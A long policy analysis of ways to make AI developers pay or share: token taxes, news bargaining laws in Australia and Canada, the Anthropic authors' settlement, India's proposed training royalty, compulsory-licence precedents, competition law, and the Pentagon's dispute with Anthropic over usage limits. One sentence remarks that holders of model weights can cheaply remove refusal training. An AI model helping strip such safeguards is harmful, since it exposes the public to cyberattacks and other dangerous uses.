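Fear of retaliation may already have slowed attempts to tax AI directly. On 13 October 2026 Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that Germany must tax the "extremely high" revenue from AI to pay for retraining workers. Later that day he said he was not talking about new taxes and wanted growth first (dpa-AFX, *Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern*, 2026). He had earlier declined to say whether he would stand by a digital tax if Trump threatened tariffs (krone.at, *Deutscher Minister will KI-Umsätze besteuern*).

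### A tax on tokens

Countries can also tax a service by the quantity delivered. On 30 October 2026 the French National Assembly voted 11 to 10 for a tax of 5.5 euro cents on every gigabyte that content companies deliver to French subscribers. The government opposes the tax and can call another vote. The tax would raise little from chatbots, because text takes up little space. If an answer is 10 kilobytes, a developer would owe 5.5 cents for every 100,000 answers.

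Tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, are a closer measure of AI use. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers bill many customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that bill. A 10 per cent tax on $1 of tokens would send 10 cents to the government of the country where the developer bills the user, even if the data centre is abroad. Only developers above a revenue threshold would pay, and only on final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

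To stop developers from under-reporting, Irwin and colleagues would enlist the cloud companies that run the models. The checks have three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's reported token count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, adjusted for language. Norway uses a similar method to tax oil.
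3. If that fails too, auditors inspect how the model actually produced its answers.

The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably. A developer can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or generate reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. So for now, the tax would depend on inspecting the models themselves, which developers will resist because it exposes trade secrets.

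Much of this machinery may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because a tax office can then check payments and invoices, as it does for value added tax. Counting tokens becomes important where use has no separate price, such as under an unlimited subscription. Irwin and colleagues also argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computation, since revenue would not fall when a developer finds a more efficient way to produce the same text. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage, so the tax on each token would halve if its price halved.

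The exemption for business purchases is harder to reconcile with the paper's aims. Irwin and colleagues want to offset the tax advantage of replacing workers with AI, but a bank that replaces its call centre with AI buys tokens as a business expense. Read literally, their rule would exempt one of the clearest cases of AI replacing workers.

#### What poorer countries would get

Irwin and colleagues claim that the tax would limit inequality between countries, because those without chips or developers could collect it from their own users. It would indeed give those countries a right to revenue that they don't have under profit taxes. But countries that spend more on AI would also collect more. At 10 per cent, a country whose residents spend $50 million a year on AI would collect $5 million, while one whose residents spend $50 billion would collect $5 billion.

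Enforcement is also weakest in the countries with the greatest need. A government can order a cloud company to hand over records if the company has data centres or a large business in its territory. If a data centre in Virginia serves users in Malawi, Malawi's tax office has to ask the company or the United States for help. Even Britain would find it difficult to ask foreign developers for "continuous auditing", according to a think-tank report by the Oxford professor Ben Ansell, described in The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026). Ansell supports an international token tax and warns that a British one alone would put British firms that rely on AI at a disadvantage.

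A developer could also leave a small market. If it earns $5 million a year in a country, it may give that up rather than let the country's auditors examine its models.

#### Open models and retaliation

Anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computers pays no token bill, so there is nothing to tax. Suppose a company can buy some work from a developer for $1.00 or do it with an open model for $1.05. A 3 per cent tax raises the developer's price to $1.03, and the company keeps buying from the developer, but a 10 per cent tax raises it to $1.10, and the company switches to the open model. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but that seems like too much surveillance to protect a sales tax. Few ordinary consumers will run their own models, so the loss of revenue would be worst if governments extended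 the tax to businesses. Developers that might lose customers to open models will also find it harder to pass the tax on, which is an advantage.

The design does least to solve the problem of retaliation. American officials object to digital services taxes because they fall mostly on American companies, as a token tax would. Irwin and colleagues answer that a coalition of countries could act together, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. An EU tax would be harder to pass because every member state has to agree. Interfax notes that Ireland has consistently opposed an EU-wide digital tax and that Germany has long been cautious about one.

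The United States may also want the revenue for itself. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would tax AI tokens to pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. An American token tax would make it harder for the US government to argue that token taxes are inherently unfair. But if it also covered tokens sold abroad, foreign governments would have to tax their users a second time or persuade the United States to share the revenue.

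## Making developers pay for news and training material

A tax reaches a developer through its customers, but publishers and authors can put pressure on it as suppliers. They can withhold material that technology companies use, or ask for a law that makes the companies pay for it. News publishers have tried this the longest, starting with search engines and social networks. Their success depended mostly on how much each company would lose without news.

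### Australia's 2021 code

In 2021 most Australian news sites relied on Google and Facebook for readers, but neither company needed any particular site. The government designed its News Media Bargaining Code to correct this imbalance. The Treasurer could "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate payments with news businesses. If talks failed, each side would make a final offer and arbitrators would choose one, normally without changing it.

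This rule discourages extreme demands. Suppose the arbitrators think a publisher's news is worth A$30 million a year. If the publisher asks for A$50 million and the platform offers A$20 million, the platform's offer is closer and wins. The publisher would have done better by asking for A$35 million.

Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, then signed deals with large publishers. Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February 2021 and stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. It also blocked pages run by health departments and emergency services, days before the country began vaccinating people against Covid-19. Within a week the government agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook agreed to restore the news. Under the amendments, the Treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice before designating it.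 Platforms and publishers would also have to try mediation before arbitration.

Facebook won these changes because the code covered only platforms that carried news. A company could avoid the code by removing news, and Facebook's block showed voters what that would be like. The government also gave up fairly little, since it wanted publishers to get deals and did not much care whether an arbitrator imposed them. Google and Facebook signed enough deals that the Treasurer never designated either company. But platforms could still avoid the code by removing news, and Facebook's parent, Meta, declined to renew its agreements in 2024, according to ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*.

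### Why Google paid in Canada and Meta left

Canada copied the Australian model in its Online News Act of 2023. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and the block is still in place more than three years later. Google agreed to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year, and in return the government exempted it from bargaining with them until 2029. Nearly two thirds of the money goes to print media, while the public broadcaster CBC can receive at most C$7 million and other broadcasters C$30 million, according to Western Standard's *Federal government in discussions with Meta over return of news content*.

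Google had more to lose than Meta from dropping news. Someone who searches for a wildfire near their town expects news about it and may switch to another search engine if Google has none. On Facebook, posts from friends and celebrities fill the space that news leaves. Social Media Today's *Canadian Government Looks to Bring News Content Back to Facebook* argues that the block proved Meta does not need news. Meta also had a reason to refuse even a modest bill, because other countries were considering similar laws and would have noticed if it paid.

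Google's agreement also fixed what it would pay, at less than the C$172 million a year that officials had estimated their draft rules would cost the company.

Meta's head of public policy in Canada, Rachel Curran, says that publishers gain more from Facebook than Facebook gains from them, because it sends them readers. The government has been trying to get the news back, which lends her some support. In November 2026 Politico reported that Meta and the government had been close to a deal before Canada's trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. According to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in exchange for an exemption from the law. The culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss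 the talks.

In *Standing up for the Online News Act and rejecting a break* (2026), the union Unifor urged Miller to reject any deal in which Meta pays less than Google. But the government has little leverage over Meta, because the company has already accepted the only consequence of not paying. Canadian taxpayers are covering part of the difference. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026) counts roughly C$1.5 billion of new or renewed public support for culture and news in Canada's 2026 budget, and concludes that the government has largely abandoned its attempt to make technology companies pay.

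### Charging platforms whether or not they carry news

In August 2026, Australia passed a law that stops technology companies from avoiding payment by dropping news. Its News Bargaining Incentive is a charge on search and social media companies that earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia, whether or not they carry news. The government first proposed a rate of 2.25 per cent of that revenue, and Parliament settled on 2.75 per cent, according to Fahey, in *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*.

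A platform with A$2 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$55 million, but it can cancel the charge by paying publishers instead. Each dollar paid to a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar paid to a smaller one cancels A$2 (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). Deals worth about A$37 million with large publishers, or A$27.5 million with smaller ones, would be enough to cancel it entirely. The platform needs agreements with at least eight news businesses, and no single agreement can cancel more than a quarter of the charge.

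The tax rules make signing even more attractive. Companies can usually deduct payments under an ordinary commercial contract from their taxable income, but they cannot deduct the charge, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*.

The government expects publishers to receive A$200 million to A$250 million a year if the platforms sign deals, or A$350 million to A$400 million if they pay the charge instead. The money from the charge also goes to news organisations, mainly according to how many editorial staff they have. So publishers as a group would receive more if the platforms refused to negotiate.

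In the first visible response to the new law, Google gave notice in November that it would end an agreement worth about A$3 million a year with an alliance of some two dozen small publishers. It said that the law offers no incentive to sign commercial deals, according to HeadTopics' *Neues Mediengesetz*. That is clearly untrue for a platform with no deals. But Google says it already has agreements with about 90 news companies, and Australia does not refund credits that exceed the charge. If Google's other deals cancel its whole charge, the small publishers' contract saves it nothing. Alternatively, Google may have decided to pay the charge. Meta is challenging the law, saying it breaches Australia's trade agreement with the United States (Constantin (2026), in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*).

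Like most digital services taxes, the charge misses chatbot companies that earn their money from subscriptions. Thubron's *Australia gives Google, Meta, and TikTok a choice* reports that Google objected to this gap when the government published its draft. Google has an obvious interest in raising this, but the gap will matter more as people get their news from chatbots instead of links.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

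Book authors had no bargaining law, but American copyright law let them seek very large damages, which gave them more power than withholding news gave publishers. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for using their books to train its chatbot, Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them. But he ruled that the company had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library".

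Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before a trial could decide the damages. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors and publishers had claimed 91 per cent of the books. The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, gave the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, which would cover about 70 per cent of each award.

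American law sets damages for deliberate copyright infringement at between $750 and $150,000 per work, and the copyright owner doesn't have to prove a loss. For 482,000 books, that is between about $360 million and $72 billion. If those had been the only two possible outcomes of a trial, settling for $1.5 billion would have been cheaper on average if Anthropic put the chance of the higher one above about 1.6 per cent. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* puts the potential damages higher, at hundreds of billions of dollars. The threat of such large damages depended on the court's decision to let a few writers sue on behalf of everyone whose books were on the list.

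The settlement does not give authors a share of Claude's future earnings. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but can keep the models it trained, and it can lawfully replace the files by buying books and scanning them. An author gets an ordinary royalty if the copy is new and nothing if it is second-hand. The payment was large for a copyright case, but it equals only about 12 days of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

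James Rubinowitz, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told the Los Angeles Times that the fight over whether training is fair use is "yesterday's war" (*Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026). This seems premature, because Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges and the settlement prevented a higher court from reviewing it. Two days after Alsup ruled, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, decided a similar case in Meta's favour but wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because the models' output could flood the market for the originals. About 350 authors left the Anthropic settlement, some hoping to win more on their own.

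### India's plan for a compulsory royalty

An Indian government committee has proposed making AI developers pay creators for training on their work. Under its working paper, which the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published in December 2025, developers could train without permission on any copyrighted work they can lawfully obtain. They would owe a percentage of their revenue once they sold the resulting system. Bose (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI vs. global giants* that they would also owe royalties for models they had already trained and sold.

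A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and distribute it to creators who had signed up. Because creators could not refuse to let developers use their work, the plan is a compulsory licence on creators' works, not on the developers' own technology.

The payments could be tiny. Suppose the government set the rate at 1 per cent, and developers together earned $1 billion a year from the covered systems. The pool would be $10 million, and if creators registered 10 million works, each work would earn an average of $1 a year. Unlike the Anthropic settlement, the payments would continue every year and grow with the developers' revenue.

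Nasscom, the technology industry's association, sat on the committee and published a dissent. It objected that creators would lose the right to decide whether developers may use their work, and that their income would depend on how well the collecting bodies were run. Nasscom represents the companies that would have to pay, but Indian broadcasters make the same complaint. *Broadcasters push back on DPIIT AI Copyright proposal, warn of market disruption* (Fazal, 2026) reports their view that voluntary licensing already works and lets them charge more for better material.

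Whether the right to refuse is worth keeping depends on who holds it. A broadcaster with exclusive cricket footage can demand a high price by threatening to withhold it. But no model would be noticeably worse without a little-known poet's work, so she would gain more from even a small royalty than from the right to refuse.

Developers also say the plan is impractical because it is hard to separate commercial AI from the research that came before it (Mint's *India bats for AI copyright regulation, as Big Tech raise key concerns*). Mondaq's *The DPIIT Working Paper On AI And Copyright* adds that companies retrain their models continually and sell them as parts of larger products. It is easy to calculate a percentage of a chatbot's subscription revenue, but nobody can say exactly how much of a phone's price comes from its AI.

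The proposal is not close to becoming law. A senior official told Mint that it was a discussion paper, "not a rule", and the public could comment until February 2026. The committee had promised a second paper by that month, but by October it had not prepared one and had gone silent, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

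Developers have also become less likely to want such a licence, since its protection from lawsuits is valuable only if they might lose. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court found that an injunction against ChatGPT would harm Indian AI development and millions of users, and that developers could not afford to train models if they needed licences from many sources. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* describes the ruling as a departure from the working paper.

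### What suppliers can do without a law

Website owners can try to keep developers out. They can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, should leave alone. Developers can ignore it, so some sites use software that recognises crawlers and blocks them. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets a site charge for each page a crawler copies.

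Blocking a crawler can hurt the site more than the developer. Google used the same crawler for its search engine and for the AI summaries that appear above the results. A publisher that blocked it to stay out of the summaries would also have disappeared from search, and few publishers can do without search traffic.

Withholding material works best when it is fresh or hard to find elsewhere. A chatbot cannot give this morning's election result using last year's newspapers, so its developer needs continuing access to news reporting. Meta, which will not pay for links to Canadian news, has bought licences for its AI products from Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and Le Monde, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). But Meta chooses its partners, and none of them is Canadian. Owners of specialised material that was never on the open web, such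 as medical scans or unedited footage, are in an even stronger position because crawlers cannot reach it.

A supplier with close competitors has almost no leverage alone. For example, ten news agencies might all report company results, and a developer might gain $100 million a year from access to any one of them. If one agency refuses to sell, the developer goes to another. If all ten refuse together, they can demand nearly $100 million, or about $10 million each. But any of them could then earn more by selling access on its own for $30 million. Competition authorities might also treat the joint refusal as a cartel. The Australian code and the Canadian law both let publishers bargain together without breaking competition law, a protection that a voluntary boycott lacks.

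Developers can also replace some human material with synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but badly for new events, because a model cannot generate the facts about them without a source.

Refusing to supply more material does not affect the copies AI developers already have. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, agreed to give OpenAI access to its users' answers. Some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest, and the site restored the answers and suspended the users. This was a small "data strike", in which people jointly withhold their data to pressure a company. Even a much larger strike would have left AI developers with years of old answers. It could have deprived them of answers about new programming tools, but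 that shortage would have taken years to matter and would have hurt other programmers first.

People can also withhold their labour. Developers hire workers to label data and grade models' answers. If those workers strike, developers can move tasks that are quick to learn to another country. Surgeons and mathematicians who write difficult test questions are harder to replace. Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but no payment for the old scripts that developers had used for training. The studios lost money every week because they needed new scripts, while the AI developers lost almost nothing.

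## Compulsory licences: Bell's patents, HIV drugs and mRNA vaccines

India's royalty plan would make writers and broadcasters license their work to AI developers. A government could also do the reverse and order a developer to license its models to others for little or no fee. No government appears to have done this yet, but several have issued such orders for other technologies. The cases of American telephone patents, HIV drugs and Covid-19 vaccines show how much a compulsory licence can achieve when the owner does not want to share.

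### The Bell System's patents

In the early 1950s, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone network through a group of companies called the Bell System. One of them, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. Another, Bell Laboratories, had invented the transistor. In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). It accused the group of shutting out other equipment makers by refusing to license patents and by buying equipment from its own factories.

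The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force, to almost any applicant for free, but it could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents. If AT&T and an applicant could not agree on a royalty, the applicant could ask the court to set one. Judge Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, mentions an applicant that did this for patents on modems. The decree also barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications.

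AT&T accepted these terms because the alternative was losing Western Electric. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, also lobbied against a break-up. The attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and in 1954 the company itself proposed compulsory licensing. Early that year, as the two sides discussed a settlement, AT&T's shares outperformed those of other large companies by about 11 per cent.

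To test whether the free patents led to more inventions, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others, matched by year, technical field and number of citations received by 1949. Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups at about the same rate. From 1955 to 1960, the average Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year, 17 per cent more than the 0.115 it would have received without the decree, as estimated from the comparison group.

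General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licences and gained nothing from the decree. They did not cite Bell's patents more often, which suggests that the overall increase was not simply due to Bell's technologies becoming more fashionable. The increase came mostly from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. AT&T had preferred to exchange licences with companies that owned useful patents, and start-ups had few to offer. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the lawsuit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started".

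Citations did not increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now build a telephone with Bell's patents, but the Bell companies that ran the network kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from other manufacturers. The free patents helped only inventors who could sell their products without AT&T's permission. The government sued again in 1974, and that case ended with the break-up of the Bell System.

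### Brazil's licence for an HIV drug

A country can also issue a compulsory licence for a foreign company's invention, because a patent is valid only where a government has granted it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets the conditions in its intellectual property treaty, TRIPS. A government must usually try to negotiate with the patent owner first, except in an emergency or for public, non-commercial use. It must pay the owner adequate compensation. Production under the licence must mainly supply the home market, as Syed explains, which is a problem for countries without a drug industry.

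Governments could save an unusually large amount on HIV drugs. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla began selling a three-drug combination for $350 per patient per year, when the patented equivalent cost $10,000 to $15,000, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. Brazil's government had promised free treatment to everyone with HIV, so it paid for the drugs itself. It paid the American company Merck $580 per patient per year for one drug, efavirenz, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*.

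Merck offered Brazil a discount of about 30 per cent on efavirenz, but Brazil wanted more. In May 2007, after the talks failed, Brazil issued its first compulsory licence and began importing Indian versions of the drug for less than a third of Merck's price. The licence saved the government about $30 million a year.

The threat of a licence had probably been saving Brazil money for years before that. Between 1998 and 2004, the country's average spending on HIV drugs per patient fell by more than 73 per cent, though it had not yet issued a compulsory licence. Besides the threat, *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil* credits the fall to local production of drugs whose patents had expired and to the government's purchasing for the whole country at once. The decline stopped in 2005, partly because patients needed newer drugs.

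*The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19* counts about twenty countries that have issued a compulsory licence for a medicine, or publicly considered one, since the WTO was founded. In some cases the announcement alone led the patent owner to offer a discount or a voluntary licence.

Merck and its competitors took these threats seriously because Indian factories were already making the drugs. Brazil needed nothing from Merck except permission, which the licence supplied. A patent owner can still retaliate by withholding its next product. When Thailand licensed an HIV drug owned by Abbott in 2007, the company withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines there. An AI developer could likewise withhold its next model, and a country would feel the loss sooner because new models appear far more often than new drugs.

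### Making an mRNA vaccine without Moderna

A competent chemist can usually copy a pill from its patent and published research. Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, are harder to copy. The manufacturer has to wrap fragile strands of RNA in tiny particles of fat of roughly the same size, and do this reliably in large batches. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the private records and experience of the people who already make these vaccines.

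In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend intellectual property rules for Covid-19 products. More than 100 countries supported the idea, but a few wealthy ones opposed it, according to Amnesty International. In June 2022, the WTO adopted a much weaker decision. For five years, eligible countries could authorise local companies to use Covid-19 vaccine patents and export any amount of the output. KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) calls the result "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction". The decision did not require Moderna or Pfizer to teach anyone how to make a vaccine.

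The World Health Organization (WHO) had meanwhile tried to supply the missing knowledge. In June 2021 it chose Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and train manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries, an approach it had used earlier for influenza vaccines. The WHO originally wanted the established manufacturers to help. Moderna and Pfizer did not cooperate, so Afrigen had to work out the process itself, according to *A passion to change the landscape and drive a renaissance*.

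Afrigen had its own vaccine candidate within six months, as *‘Our project, your problem?’* reports. *From lab to mass production* attributes this mainly to expert advice, including from scientists at the US National Institutes of Health who had done foundational work on mRNA vaccines. Outsiders can therefore rebuild know-how without the owner's help if enough other experts have it and will share it. But a candidate still has to go through trials and mass production, and the programme faced uncertain funding and possible patent lawsuits. By the time Afrigen had made its candidate, most people in rich countries had already received a vaccine.

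Courts can order a company to teach others how to use its technology. According to the US Department of Justice, one American consent decree required a maker of tabulating machines to give licensees technical information for five years, and another required two manufacturers of electrical products to give potential competitors technical help at capped prices. The Bell decree also required the company to provide technical information. These orders bound American companies, which American judges could punish for disobeying. South Africa had no such power over Moderna's staff in Massachusetts. Even a company that obeys such an order can send incomplete manuals and its least helpful engineers.

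### Why model weights are different

An order to license an AI model would resemble the drug licences in some ways and the vaccine programme in others.

| | Patented drug | Manufacturing know-how | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the information public? | Yes, in the patent | Mostly not | Only if the developer publishes them |
| What does the owner have to do? | Nothing | Teach | Hand over a file |
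| What else does the recipient need? | A factory | A factory and trained staff | Chips, electricity and engineers |
| Can a court reverse the transfer? | Yes, by stopping production | Only in part | Not once copies have spread |

An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, so a compulsory licence only has to remove a legal barrier. But developers keep the weights of their leading models secret. The TRIPS rule that Brazil relied on covers patents and gives governments no right to secret files, and another part of the treaty requires governments to protect trade secrets. A government that wanted the weights would need a different law, and it would need the developer to comply.

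Once a developer complies, transferring a model is far easier than teaching someone to make vaccines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about 13 minutes, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

Running the copy is harder. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has just enough memory to hold this model and serve a modest number of users. A national health service might need hundreds of such servers. A start-up with a developer's weights but no chips would be unable to offer the model to users, much as the telephone makers of 1956 could use Bell's patents but had no way to sell their telephones.

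The recipient would also fall behind. It could not learn from the weights how the developer prepared its data or trained the model, so it could adapt the model but might not be able to build the next one. A licence that covered a single model could lose much of its value within a year. To remain useful, the licence would have to cover future models too, which would give the developer reason to fight it much harder.

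Location matters more for weights than for patents. Brazil could license efavirenz without Merck's cooperation because Brazil had granted the patent, but it could not copy model weights from a server in Virginia. A foreign government could only fine the developer or ban its services until the developer handed over the weights, and the developer might prefer to leave the market. Some developers run their models in data centres abroad, so a government could try to seize a copy from a data centre on its own territory. But the file would probably be encrypted, and a developer that expected the order could delete it.

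The developer's home state does not have this problem, since it can punish the company and its managers directly. But it has to consider that nobody can recall copied weights if an appeal court overturns the licence after the transfer, whereas a factory that loses a drug licence can stop making the drug. Anyone who has the weights can also cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a cyberattack.

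A government could limit this danger by giving the weights only to a few approved operators, which would run the model in secure data centres and sell access at a regulated price. But each additional operator would be another target for thieves. The government could instead order the developer to sell access through its API, which avoids that risk because the weights never leave the company. It would then have to stop the developer from cutting customers off unfairly.

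### When competition law makes a company deal with others

Apart from powers under defence law, the most obvious legal basis for such an order is competition law, but American courts seldom use it to make companies share. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications law required Verizon, a descendant of the Bell System, to let competitors use its local telephone network, and a customer of one competitor sued because Verizon had given that competitor poor service. The Supreme Court ruled that the poor service did not violate competition law, which generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The Court warned that forced sharing could discourage investment and turn judges into "central planners".

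The court left a narrow exception for a monopolist that ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. In 1985 it had accepted such a claim against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains, who had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. A developer that has never licensed its weights has no such arrangement to end. A developer that cut off a profitable API customer for launching a competing product would be closer to the Aspen case, but the customer would first have to prove that the developer was a monopolist.

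European law also allows most refusals. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice set three conditions for such a claim, which Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability* summarises. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it must have no objective justification, and access must be indispensable. The publisher could still deliver newspapers by post or sell them in shops, so access was not indispensable and its claim did not meet the test.

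The court relaxed this test in February 2025. The Italian energy company Enel had an app that helped drivers find charging stations, and Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. The app could survive without Android Auto, so Google would probably have won under *Bronner*. But in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that access need not be indispensable if a dominant company developed its platform for others to use and access would make their product more attractive. The company may have to do the technical work that access requires, for appropriate payment and within a reasonable time.

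Clifford Chance (2025) explains the distinction by comparing Android Auto with the newspaper's delivery network, which the owner built for its own use. An API looks much more like Android Auto, because a developer creates it so that other companies can build products with the model. Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, add that a dominant company that opens its platform and later obstructs particular users is likely to break the law. Secret weights look more like the delivery network, so anyone who demanded them would probably still have to show that they were indispensable. *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (I)* (2025), on the competition-law blog Chillin'Competition, points out that it is unclear how far the ruling extends even for ordinary platforms.

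These rules apply only to a dominant company. European courts usually presume that a company with more than half of a market is dominant, but several developers currently sell general-purpose models of similar ability. If Anthropic refused to serve a maker of legal software, that company could use a model from OpenAI or Google instead, so a claim against Anthropic would probably fail in both Europe and the United States. A claim would be more plausible against a developer that had a far better model than its rivals, or the only model for some specialised task, such as designing a certain type of drug.

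A developer could also defend a refusal on safety grounds. Under the Android Auto ruling, a company may refuse access that would endanger the security or integrity of its platform. The ruling does not mention dangers to the public, such as a model that could help somebody make a weapon, but a judge would probably take them seriously.

A successful claim might still bring access too late. Enel launched its app in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled almost seven years later. A model that was far ahead when the developer refused access would be obsolete after that long, so the claimant would need a court or regulator to order access while the case continued. A successful claimant would also have to pay for access, so these rules help companies that can afford a developer's services more than people who cannot.

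### Would developers stop investing?

Like a tax payable in shares, a compulsory licence could discourage investment. How much depends on when the licence starts and what competitors pay for it. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to build and would earn $8 billion a year, after running costs, for two years before a better one replaced it. Without a compulsory licence, the developer would make $6 billion. If a free licence took effect immediately and competition wiped out the earnings, the developer would lose $10 billion. If the licence started after a year and competitors paid $3 billion in royalties, the developer would make $1 billion. That might still be too little, because developers also need the profits from successful models to cover their losses on failed ones.

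Some of the best evidence on this question comes from the Bell decree, and it is fairly reassuring. AT&T's own inventors cited Bell's older patents less often after the decree, but the decline was less than a third as large as the increase in citations by other companies. AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5 per cent of its revenue from 1949 to 1960, and Bell Laboratories grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960.

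But AT&T had little reason to worry about losing its patents. Regulators let it charge telephone customers enough to earn a return on its investments, which no AI developer can count on. It could still earn royalties on new patents, and the patents it had to license for free mostly helped industries that the decree had barred it from entering. That bar did lead AT&T to move its research towards telecommunications. For a developer such as Anthropic, an order to license its leading model would affect the product that brings in most of its revenue.

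A government could copy the decree's distinction between old and new technology, letting outsiders use existing models for free while developers charged royalties on later ones. As with a one-time tax on shares, investors would have to believe that the government would not repeat the order. A developer that expected the first order might still hold back its best model until after the cut-off date. AT&T seems to have tried a similar delay with its pending patents, which took unusually long to get through the patent office from early 1955. Patents issued after the decree could earn royalties.

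## The Pentagon's attempt to dictate terms to Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, came close to ordering Anthropic to license its models. The department demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and defence contractors. By late November the Pentagon still had not got the terms it wanted, although an appeals court had upheld part of the punishment.

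### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's usage policy was looser than the policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, weapons that choose and kill their targets without human involvement). Anthropic had no direct way to enforce these limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model that the military had installed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

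In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the policy with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. Anthropic also believed that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

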